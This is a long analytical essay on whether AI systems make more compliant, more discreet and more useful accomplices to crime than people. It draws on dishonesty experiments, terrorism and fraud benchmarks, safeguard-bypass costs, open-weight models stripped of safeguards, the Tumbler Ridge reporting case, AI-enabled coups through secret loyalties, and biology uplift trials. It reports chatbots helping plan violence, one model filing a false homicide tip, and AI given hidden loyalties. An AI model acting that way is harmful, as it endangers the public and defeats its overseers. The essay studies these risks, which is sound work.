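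The four models, all now out of date, could refuse but seldom did so by default. In the die game, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the request cut their compliance sharply. General reminders about honesty also worked on GPT-4, the oldest of the four, but the other three still mostly complied.

Delegating also made the people giving the orders less honest. In separate experiments, about 95% of people reported their own die rolls honestly, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could instead set a dial on a simple program anywhere from accuracy to profit. The dial let them profit from a lie without spelling it out. When people had to write instructions in ordinary language, the difference mostly disappeared: in the die game they did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from other people, and in the tax task they requested only slightly more. A committed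 attacker has no such scruples, but the effect could matter for fraud, where someone might tell an AI agent to make money and not ask how.

### From petty cheating to violence

The lies in these experiments were far less serious than violence. The stakes were tiny, the only victim was a charity that received a little less, and plenty of fairly honest people would tell such a lie. Far fewer would help with a killing. But developers also try much harder to stop models from helping with violence than from lying about a die roll, and the models complied less when the lie looked like tax evasion. People and models would presumably both comply less with requests to help with violence, but the experiments cannot show whose compliance would fall further, and nobody could ethically run that test on people.

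The human agents were also strangers, recruited online to match the US population. A plotter would more likely approach friends, relatives or people who share the cause. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A high refusal rate among strangers therefore matters most to a loner with nobody suitable to ask, since someone in an extremist group may have friends who are already willing.

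The experiments fit Amodei's dictators better, because the agents were paid to follow orders. Repression becomes harder as more people have to agree to it. If three people each have a 40% chance of obeying and decide independently, all three obey only about 6% of the time. Ten people all obey about once in 10,000 times. Real rulers get far more compliance than this, because they choose loyal officers and punish disobedience. Copies of one model don't decide independently, because they have the same training, so if one copy accepts an order, the rest probably will too.

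### How often chatbots help

Other tests measure how often chatbots help but don't put the same requests to people. In November and December 2025, the broadcaster CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios involving violent attacks. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys. The chatbots helped in about 75% of responses.

The chatbots differed widely. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the search assistant Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases.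 IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* counts more than 700 responses in total, or roughly 70 for each chatbot, so Perplexity and Meta AI differed by only about two responses, but the gap between those two and Claude is far too large to be chance.

The test counted some things as help, such as maps, that are easy to find elsewhere. But most adults who heard a 13-year-old talk about an attack would not find him a map, so the test is relevant to premise 4 even where a search engine would have given the same help.

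Tech Against Terrorism, the monitoring organisation that Hadley directs, set a stricter standard for its benchmark. Its report *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Roughly a quarter of the 43% of responses that were not outright refusals were therefore of little use.

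DW's overall figure of 32% usable answers is an average across very different systems. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and that other people had already removed the safeguards from two of those. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of requests, and all the answers from these two were usable, the share for the other 25 would still be about 27%. So the two models without safeguards do not explain most of the result.

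Hadley calls the figures a lower bound because the testers asked each question only once, in English, and did not follow up. This is fair for what a persistent user could get the models to say, but the figures could overstate how much the models would help a real attack, since a usable answer may not be enough to make an attack work.

In October, the organisation published a larger test of more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations. Here's how they responded* explains that a model failed if it answered even one question about mass-casualty attacks fully and specifically, or if it scored under 90 out of 100. This standard is very strict, since a model that gave such an answer to only one question in 200 on average would have about a 63% chance of failing a test of 200 such questions. The standard makes sense if a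 single answer could be disastrous, but the result does not mean that three in five models usually help terrorists.

### Fraud, and who is asking

The lowest rate of help comes from a study of fraud by researchers at AISI, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). They gave 14 models sequences of 12 requests about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Another model graded the answers, after the researchers had checked its grades against those of human experts. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and only 5.6% of the answers contained material at least good enough for a criminal to use immediately.

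The researchers also varied whether a request seemed to come from a lone criminal with little technical skill, a lone criminal with technical knowledge, or an organised group. This made little difference. On the scale of their statistical analysis, the gap between the most and least helpful models was 4.82, while the gap between types of requester was 0.35. The wording of the requests also mattered much more than the type of requester.

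A human specialist would probably care who was asking. An experienced fraudster has good reason to turn away a clumsy beginner who might get them both arrested. An AI that treats everyone alike is therefore most useful to people human criminals would not want as partners. But the study does not show that beginners benefit as much from a model as experts do. The researchers wrote the requests for every type of criminal in advance, and a real beginner might ask worse questions or fail to notice a bad answer.

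### Willing help and useful help

The rates in these studies differ partly because the researchers counted different things as help.

| Test | Requests | How often the models helped | Comparison with people | Comparison with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Cheating at dice and on tax | About 95% and 60% | Yes; people complied 25% to 40% of the time | Not relevant |
| CCDH and CNN | Violent attacks | About 75% | None | None reported |
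| Tech Against Terrorism, July | Terrorism | About a third | None | Automated searches |
| Mai and colleagues | Fraud and cybercrime | 11.5% gave more than generic information | None | Experts' judgement |

Only the first study included people, and it did not involve serious crime. The others can show that AI often helps, but not that it helps more often than a person would. For most violent crimes, it is probably safe to assume that AI helps more often than a random stranger would. That assumption is much less safe for fraud, because many criminals sell their services to others.

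Two of the studies tried to account for what a search engine could provide. Mai and colleagues relied on experts to judge what a search would find, and the experts judged that 67.5% of the answers offered nothing more. Tech Against Terrorism used software to run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answers. Running the searches is better than guessing, but a would-be attacker may be worse at searching than a competent person, so the method could underestimate how much the model helps that attacker.

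None of the three tests of criminal requests measured whether the help would work, so an AI that is more willing than a person to help with a crime may still not be able to help competently. Tech Against Terrorism found that nine of the 27 models it tested gave at least one detailed and technically accurate answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. But an accurate answer is only part of a plan. In Anthropic's trials, even biologists with doctorates wrote plans with critical errors when they had a model that did not refuse.

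### What safeguards cost an attacker

Providers combine safeguards that act at different points. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Filters are separate programs that can block the user's request or the model's answer. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also lists monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies. Account monitoring works more slowly because it depends on patterns across many conversations.

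All of these have to deal with harmless users and attackers who may ask the same question. Hadley points out that safety training teaches a model both to be useful to a legitimate researcher and to refuse a malicious one. Stricter safeguards also turn away more students, doctors and novelists. A human accomplice usually has more information. A friend who works out what a plan is for can refuse all further help, whereas a chatbot has mainly what the user types and no record of what the same person asked another company's chatbot.

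Safeguards make misuse slower and less reliable, but determined users have got past them, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found ways round them in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a general way past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

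These times are for experts whose job is to break safeguards. A novice might need much longer or never succeed, unless someone shares a method that works, which the novice could then use almost immediately until the provider notices and closes the gap. Six hours may be enough to stop someone acting on an impulse, but it would hardly delay a plotter who has months. Many users try again after a refusal. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the chatbots in GAO's test gave investigators information about attacks despite initial refusals, and some participants in RAND's hacking trial had to follow up several times after a refusal.

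An attacker can also choose between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models. The estimates ranged from $24, for one model in one field, to more than $14,000. An attacker has no reason to spend $14,000 if the $24 model is good enough for the job. Strong safeguards on the best model therefore block access only to abilities that weaker and less protected models lack. That may still be a lot, since the best models are often the first to gain a dangerous ability.

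### When users choose what a model refuses

An attacker who uses an open-weight model may have no safeguards to get past, because other people have already published versions without them. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories offering uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Every model that had been stripped of its safeguards failed the group's October test. The ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety, and a stripped version scored about 3.

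Premise 4 is therefore almost certainly true of some AI systems, however well the leading companies protect theirs. Whether this matters depends on how capable those systems are. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and can give little help even when it complies. Hadley also notes that removing safeguards can damage a model's performance.

The fraud study shows that a model less likely to refuse can also be less knowledgeable. Mai and colleagues tested two models with their safeguards removed, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use or better, about four times the overall rate. But Mistral Medium, with its safeguards in place, scored higher on gathering information than the version of Llama without safeguards. When asked to write backstories for fake dating profiles, one of the models without safeguards produced usable material but also advised the user to be honest and not to invent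 a persona.

Larger open-weight models are more capable but harder to run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, make it far too big for a home computer. Hadley argues that this is only a practical barrier, because someone with enough computing power could run a version without safeguards and let others use it over the internet. Hadley also knew of no major developer that had tried to remove the safeguards from its own open-weight model before release and published the results.

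According to Hadley, terrorists like technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and a stripped model would suit them almost perfectly. But The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of extremists using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Extremists may find ordinary chatbots good enough, or may not think stripped models are worth the effort. However, people can run stripped models on their own machines, where no company would see them, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a service like ChatGPT.

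Hadley's preferred solution is to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would ruin its other abilities. No developer has convincingly shown in public how to do this.

Another approach would be to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. This may be especially difficult for hacking, because a model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of it without having read about attacks. It might work better in fields that depend on specific facts the model could not easily work out. Users could train the missing material back in, but they would have to find it and know how to train a very large model, which is much harder than downloading a version whose safeguards somebody else has already removed.

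## Whether an AI accomplice protects or exposes its user

Every accomplice knows something that could send the others to prison. An accomplice may inform for money or a lighter sentence, talk after a quarrel, make a careless mistake, or turn out to be an undercover officer. Premise 5 is that AI doesn't inform or defect, so someone who relies on it is less likely to get caught.

A plotter's risk of exposure rises quickly with the number of human accomplices. If each accomplice independently has a one in ten chance of giving the plot away, the chance of exposure is 10% with one accomplice, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. Real accomplices are not independent, since one arrest often leads to the arrest of the others.

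### The terrorist's dilemma

Accomplices can expose a group even when none of them talks to the police. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that members of covert groups often have different aims from their leaders. They may use more violence than the leaders think useful, or waste the group's money. To control them, leaders have to send orders, check on people and keep financial records, and the police can intercept the messages and seize the records. Leaders who communicate less are safer but have less control. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, one of the groups Shapiro studied, kept payroll records despite the danger.

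AI would spare a plotter most of this, because it needs no wages and has no rival faction to join. AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, so the plotter still has to monitor them, but can do so without telling another person about the plot.

Police hear about many plots from people who know the plotters. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) examined the cases of 225 people charged in the United States with jihadist terrorism after 9/11. Informants and tips from families or communities started roughly a third of the investigations.

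Even people who act alone tend to tell someone. Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014), and in 64% of cases the offender had told family or friends that they intended to commit terrorism-related acts. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning an attack. But all of those attacks went ahead, so the people who knew often did not tell anyone who could stop them.

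Someone who needs no human helpers gives the police fewer chances to discover the plan. A chatbot might even replace the friend a lone attacker would otherwise have told. But how much AI protects the person depends on what they would have done without it. Using AI in place of five accomplices removes a large risk of being exposed. Someone who would have worked alone and told nobody didn't face that risk, and confiding in a company's chatbot creates a record that somebody else can read.

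### What the company can see

Most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers, so the company can store their conversations and search them for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Automated systems flag possible violence, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and pass a small number on for deeper investigation. If a case shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. In an earlier statement, OpenAI had said only that it "may refer" imminent threats. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

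Using a chatbot does not always expose a person more than using a search engine, which can also keep records. But people type a few words into a search engine, while they may tell a chatbot what they want to do, to whom and why. The extra detail makes the chatbot more useful as an adviser but riskier to confide in.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

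O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff considered referring it to the police. They did not identify "credible and imminent planning", so they closed the account without telling the police. The attacker also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

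O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the first account if it found it today. Some months before the letter, the company had made its criteria more flexible to account for people who plan violence but never tell ChatGPT the target, method and time. If it had reviewed old cases then, it might have reported this one before the attack. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would review earlier cases under the new standards, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this.

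The lawsuits go further than OpenAI's version of events. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the user's account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. By November there were 41 suits, including one the provincial government filed in September over the failure to notify the authorities.

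OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all of the lawsuits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares ChatGPT to a therapist, because California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That answers the narrow legal point but leaves open whether a company that has read the messages should have some duty of its own.

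Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but by early December no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. On 3 December, the judge ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The logs run to thousands of messages, far more than a human accomplice could repeat in court.

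The attacker may also have had a human accomplice. In October, US prosecutors charged a 30-year-old from Washington state with conspiracy to commit murder. The accused allegedly communicated with the attacker for six months and at times tried to talk her out of the attack, but also helped her and never told the police (ABC News, *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*, 2026). These allegations remain unproven. According to the RCMP (2026), Canada's federal police, the US investigation began soon after one of the online platforms the attacker had used gave them information, within days of the killings. The RCMP did not name the platform.

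If the allegations are true, the human accomplice and OpenAI both kept the secret, though OpenAI knew less. The main difference is that the accomplice allegedly argued against the attack. *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, cites reports that ChatGPT instead gave the attacker advice.

Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. It would have come eight months before the attack, and the police would have had to judge from a set of messages whether an angry teenager was dangerous.

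### Two cases in Florida

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says records show that the suspect asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. A year after the shooting, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, in addition to a civil inquiry that Uthmeier had already begun.

Bond (2026), in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find online. OpenAI also said that after the shooting it identified an account connected to the suspect and passed the information to the police. When Florida opened its criminal investigation, it was not publicly known whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the account before the attack. The suspect was then awaiting trial, and both the suspect's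 guilt and OpenAI's liability were still allegations.

OpenAI's defence is about uplift. Even if it is right, it may not help the company on exposure, because a chatbot that adds nothing to what a search engine offers may still be the only place where someone has explained what they intend to do.

The other Florida case ended with an arrest before anyone was hurt. A 25-year-old analyst at an investment bank described to ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages, and the information reached the FBI, which brought in local investigators who found that he had also been stalking her. According to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), he pleaded guilty and received an eight-year non-custodial sentence with two years of electronic monitoring. The court also banned him from contacting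 her or owning weapons.

The guilty plea makes this case better established than the other two, although it does not prove that he would have carried out the murder. The case is good evidence that confiding in a chatbot can get someone caught. He might have told a friend instead, but the friend might not have taken him seriously.

Known cases are a skewed sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies catch plots. After an attack, journalists and lawyers look for warnings the company missed, while a warning the police handle quietly may never become public.

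### Privacy and the duty to report

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. He called OpenAI's promised changes "cold comfort" to those affected, The Logic reported. The argument for such rules is that a company may be the only outsider that knows about a plot, and without a rule, its own staff decide how much danger warrants contacting the police.

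In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes making companies report more users to the police. He argues that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent users to investigation and encourage companies to monitor everyone more closely. The same duty could then spread to emails and other private writing. Geist would instead make companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make, and would judge them by whether they followed their own procedures. But checking only whether OpenAI followed its procedures would have missed a flaw in them. OpenAI says its staff applied the threshold it had in June 2025, and the company has since decided that the threshold was wrong.

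Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell fantasy from intent, and that a low threshold for flagging users could catch a novelist working out a murder plot. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats to Dario Amodei. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. Al Jazeera also reported in October that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

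Even a good detection system would accuse many innocent people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them (one in a million) are planning serious violence. If an automated system catches 99% of those 500 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users, it flags 495 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless people and keep 90% of the dangerous ones, the company sends the police about 5,400 names, of which about one in 12 is a real threat.

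Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Phoning or visiting 12 people may be justified to stop a murder, but 12 armed raids would not be. Looser criteria would catch more of the dangerous people but make the list much longer. Police who get too many false warnings may start to ignore warnings altogether.

A legal duty to report threats might also change less than its supporters hope. Emily Laidlaw, who teaches law at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. If the law required reports only of imminent and credible threats, OpenAI could still have decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

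Others would start with how chatbots behave. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University warns against only requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations, and wants regulation of the design decisions that come first. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society told NPR that chatbots are built to be agreeable, which is dangerous when a user is thinking about harming someone. Better design would help people who can still be talked out of violence, but companies would still have to decide what to do about those who can't.

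A bill that Canada's government introduced in June 2026 is closer to Geist's position than to Eby's. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour and take emergency measures in crises. Fines could reach 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. Operators would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting in a crisis. But according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the transparency rules would require them to publish their policies and statistics, not to report incidents. Parliament was still considering the bill in late October, when the Department of Justice Canada tabled its assessment of the bill's effects on constitutional rights.

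For now, whether using ChatGPT exposes a plotter depends on OpenAI's own policy and how well its staff apply it. The policy has become stricter since June 2025, so confiding in ChatGPT is probably riskier than it was when OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account.

### Models with no company watching

All of this assumes that a company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model never sees what people type when they run it on their own computers, so a law requiring the developer to report threats would make no difference in those cases.

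The user may still leave other evidence. Police can seize the computer, and a plotter who buys materials, travels or talks to other people can attract attention. But police first need a reason to look at that person, which the chatbot company gave them in the Florida murder plot.

People who want AI's help with a crime therefore face a choice similar to the one Shapiro describes. They can use the most capable models on services that monitor their users, or privately run models that are weaker or more expensive. Giving up the best models hinders someone attempting a difficult attack, but not someone whose crime a mediocre model can help with.

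Stricter reporting could push careful plotters towards private models, but it would still catch careless and impulsive people, possibly including the lone attackers who most need an adviser. Disciplined groups are more likely to avoid services that report their users, and they also have more accomplices for AI to replace. Premise 5 is therefore more convincing for organised plotters who run their own models than for a loner who confides in ChatGPT.

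### Coups with fewer conspirators

Heads of government and AI companies have even less to fear from a provider, because they may control the AI themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that future AI could let a small group seize power without the human cooperation that coups have always needed. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse to take part or expose the plot. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

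Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this restraint. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone who helps build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that systems that seem to serve the state or the public would help that person when needed. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons development.

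In each case, fewer people have to know. If each conspirator has a one in ten chance of exposing the plot, as assumed earlier, cutting their number from ten to two lowers the chance of exposure from 65% to 19%. The real difference could be larger, because officers who would keep quiet about a plot may still refuse to fire on a crowd.

The argument applies to AI more capable than today's and armed forces that depend on it much more. Until both exist, a coup still needs people with guns. An AI's secret loyalty also has to get past the engineers who build and test it, any of whom might notice it and speak out. That protection would weaken if AI did most of the work of building its successors, since few people would then understand how they were made.

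Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and limits to keep any one person from controlling too much of a country's military AI. AI could then strengthen the restraint on coup leaders instead of removing it, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would have no career or family that a leader could threaten. But a leader who could retrain the system could remove its refusals, so the protection works only if retraining requires the agreement of several people who do not answer to that leader.

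## How far advice becomes practical skill

Premise 6, that an AI's advice carries over into action, is harder to satisfy in a laboratory than on a computer, because a person still has to do the work by hand. Many people who doubt that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon give this as their main reason.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that is hard to put into words, either because it depends on physical technique or because the person doesn't notice having it. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a laboratory safety specialist describes picking up such knowledge "here and there" over nearly three decades.

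Biology seems to need a lot of practical skill, because living things are sensitive to how people handle them and don't always behave as expected. An experienced biologist may notice that something is going wrong well before a beginner would. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, includes muscle memory and sense memory among these skills and argues that people learn them from hands-on mentors, not from reading. If that is right, much of what a novice needs was never in the text that language models learn from. The novice may also be unable to describe a problem well enough to ask about it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed even though it had a member trained in virology, which fits this view.

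Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Some of it is judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, some is physical skill, and some is spread across a team. They estimate that a novice can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. As evidence that novices can learn the basics, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at high school, who compete each year to engineer biological systems.

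That is a fair objection to treating all laboratory skill as a single high barrier. But students in a competition usually have teachers, teammates and a working laboratory, and a lone attacker may have none of these. How much protection the barrier gives depends on which skills an attack needs and whether the attacker can learn them alone.

Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology had already partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge before AI. A video, for example, can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in a manual. The question for premise 6 is therefore how much AI adds for someone who can already watch the videos.

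### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how far AI advice becomes practical skill. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some questions about biology.

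Participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for stages in making a virus: a basic handling skill, then three core tasks, then a measurement task. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but were given only a goal for each task and had to work out what to use and how. They could not ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

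The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Relative uplift was 0.79, and absolute uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also published the success rate for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
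|---|---|---|
| Basic handling skill | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference in the table is statistically significant. The difference on the first core task came closest. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI passed that task, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference is significant. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. Researchers who make this many comparisons should expect an occasional significant result by chance, so the difference in pass rates is only suggestive.

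After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

Partial progress gives the clearest sign that AI helped. The researchers divided the four harder tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that is ahead at one step of a task will usually still be ahead at the next. In a separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. RAND's hacking trial had a similar result, with AI helping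 novices most at the start.

If success at one task had been unrelated to success at another, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual shares were several times higher. This is partly because people had to pass the first core task before trying the third, but it also suggests that the same few able people did well at all the tasks.

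At least some novices can learn this kind of work in eight weeks from the internet alone if they have an equipped laboratory. More than half of the internet group passed the first core task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. A lack of tacit knowledge evidently stops most beginners but not all, and it stops many more of them at some tasks than at others.

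### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish the core tasks. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would, and outside experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference the researchers had assumed. But when only about 6% finish, a group that size has four or five successes, and one or two lucky people can change the result.

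The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose 6% of novices would finish without AI, AI truly doubles this to 12%, and each group has 77 people.

1. The difference between the two groups varies by chance. Its standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is √[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 77], or about 4.6 percentage points.
2. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is about 7.5 points.
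3. The true difference is 6 points, about a third of a standard error below that line.
4. In a normal distribution, about 37% of results fall above a line in that position.

A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling nearly two times in three. Hong and colleagues estimated a 36% chance or so of detecting a doubling of the odds, which at such low rates is almost the same as a doubling of the rate. The actual chance was probably lower, because the exact test they used is stricter when the numbers are small. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Even by the simpler method above, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

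The trial is more useful for putting an upper bound on the effect. The 95% interval for relative uplift in completing all three core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half, but not easily with AI tripling it.

That is a useful check on Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling, which rested on measurements from the same period. For novices in a real laboratory, a doubling remains possible but a tripling looks unlikely. Because the baseline is low, even the top of the interval would raise the completion rate only from 6.6% to about 17%, and more than four in five novices would still fail.

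### A pilot with ten people

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had earlier run a similar but much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten colleagues who had never worked in a laboratory and gave them a harmless three-day procedure. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

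The apparent relative uplift of 3 rests on very weak evidence. If AI made no difference and four of these ten people were always going to succeed, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers called the study a pilot and did not claim a significant result.

In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and process video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

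The Los Alamos researchers concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people succeed and fail. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, but the larger trial shows the danger of using such hard tasks. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, the result reveals very little unless the researchers also measure progress through the steps, as Hong and colleagues did. Detailed observation can explain how AI helps or misleads somebody, but measuring how often it changes the outcome requires a comparison with enough people.

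### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One reading of the larger trial is that a lack of practical skill still holds novices back, and that a chatbot's advice cannot make up for it. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people wanted to be shown what to do. Participants who used AI more did no better at the first core task. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

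*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, compares it with the study of written biology questions by Zhang and colleagues, where AI helped novices much more than it did in the trial. It concludes that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Something similar seems true of professionals. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Peter Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory.

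On the other reading, the trial measured how much the models of mid-2025 could help people who were not very good at using them. Participants had four hours of training in AI, and two in five of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse. Someone with a serious purpose and several months might learn to use the models much better.

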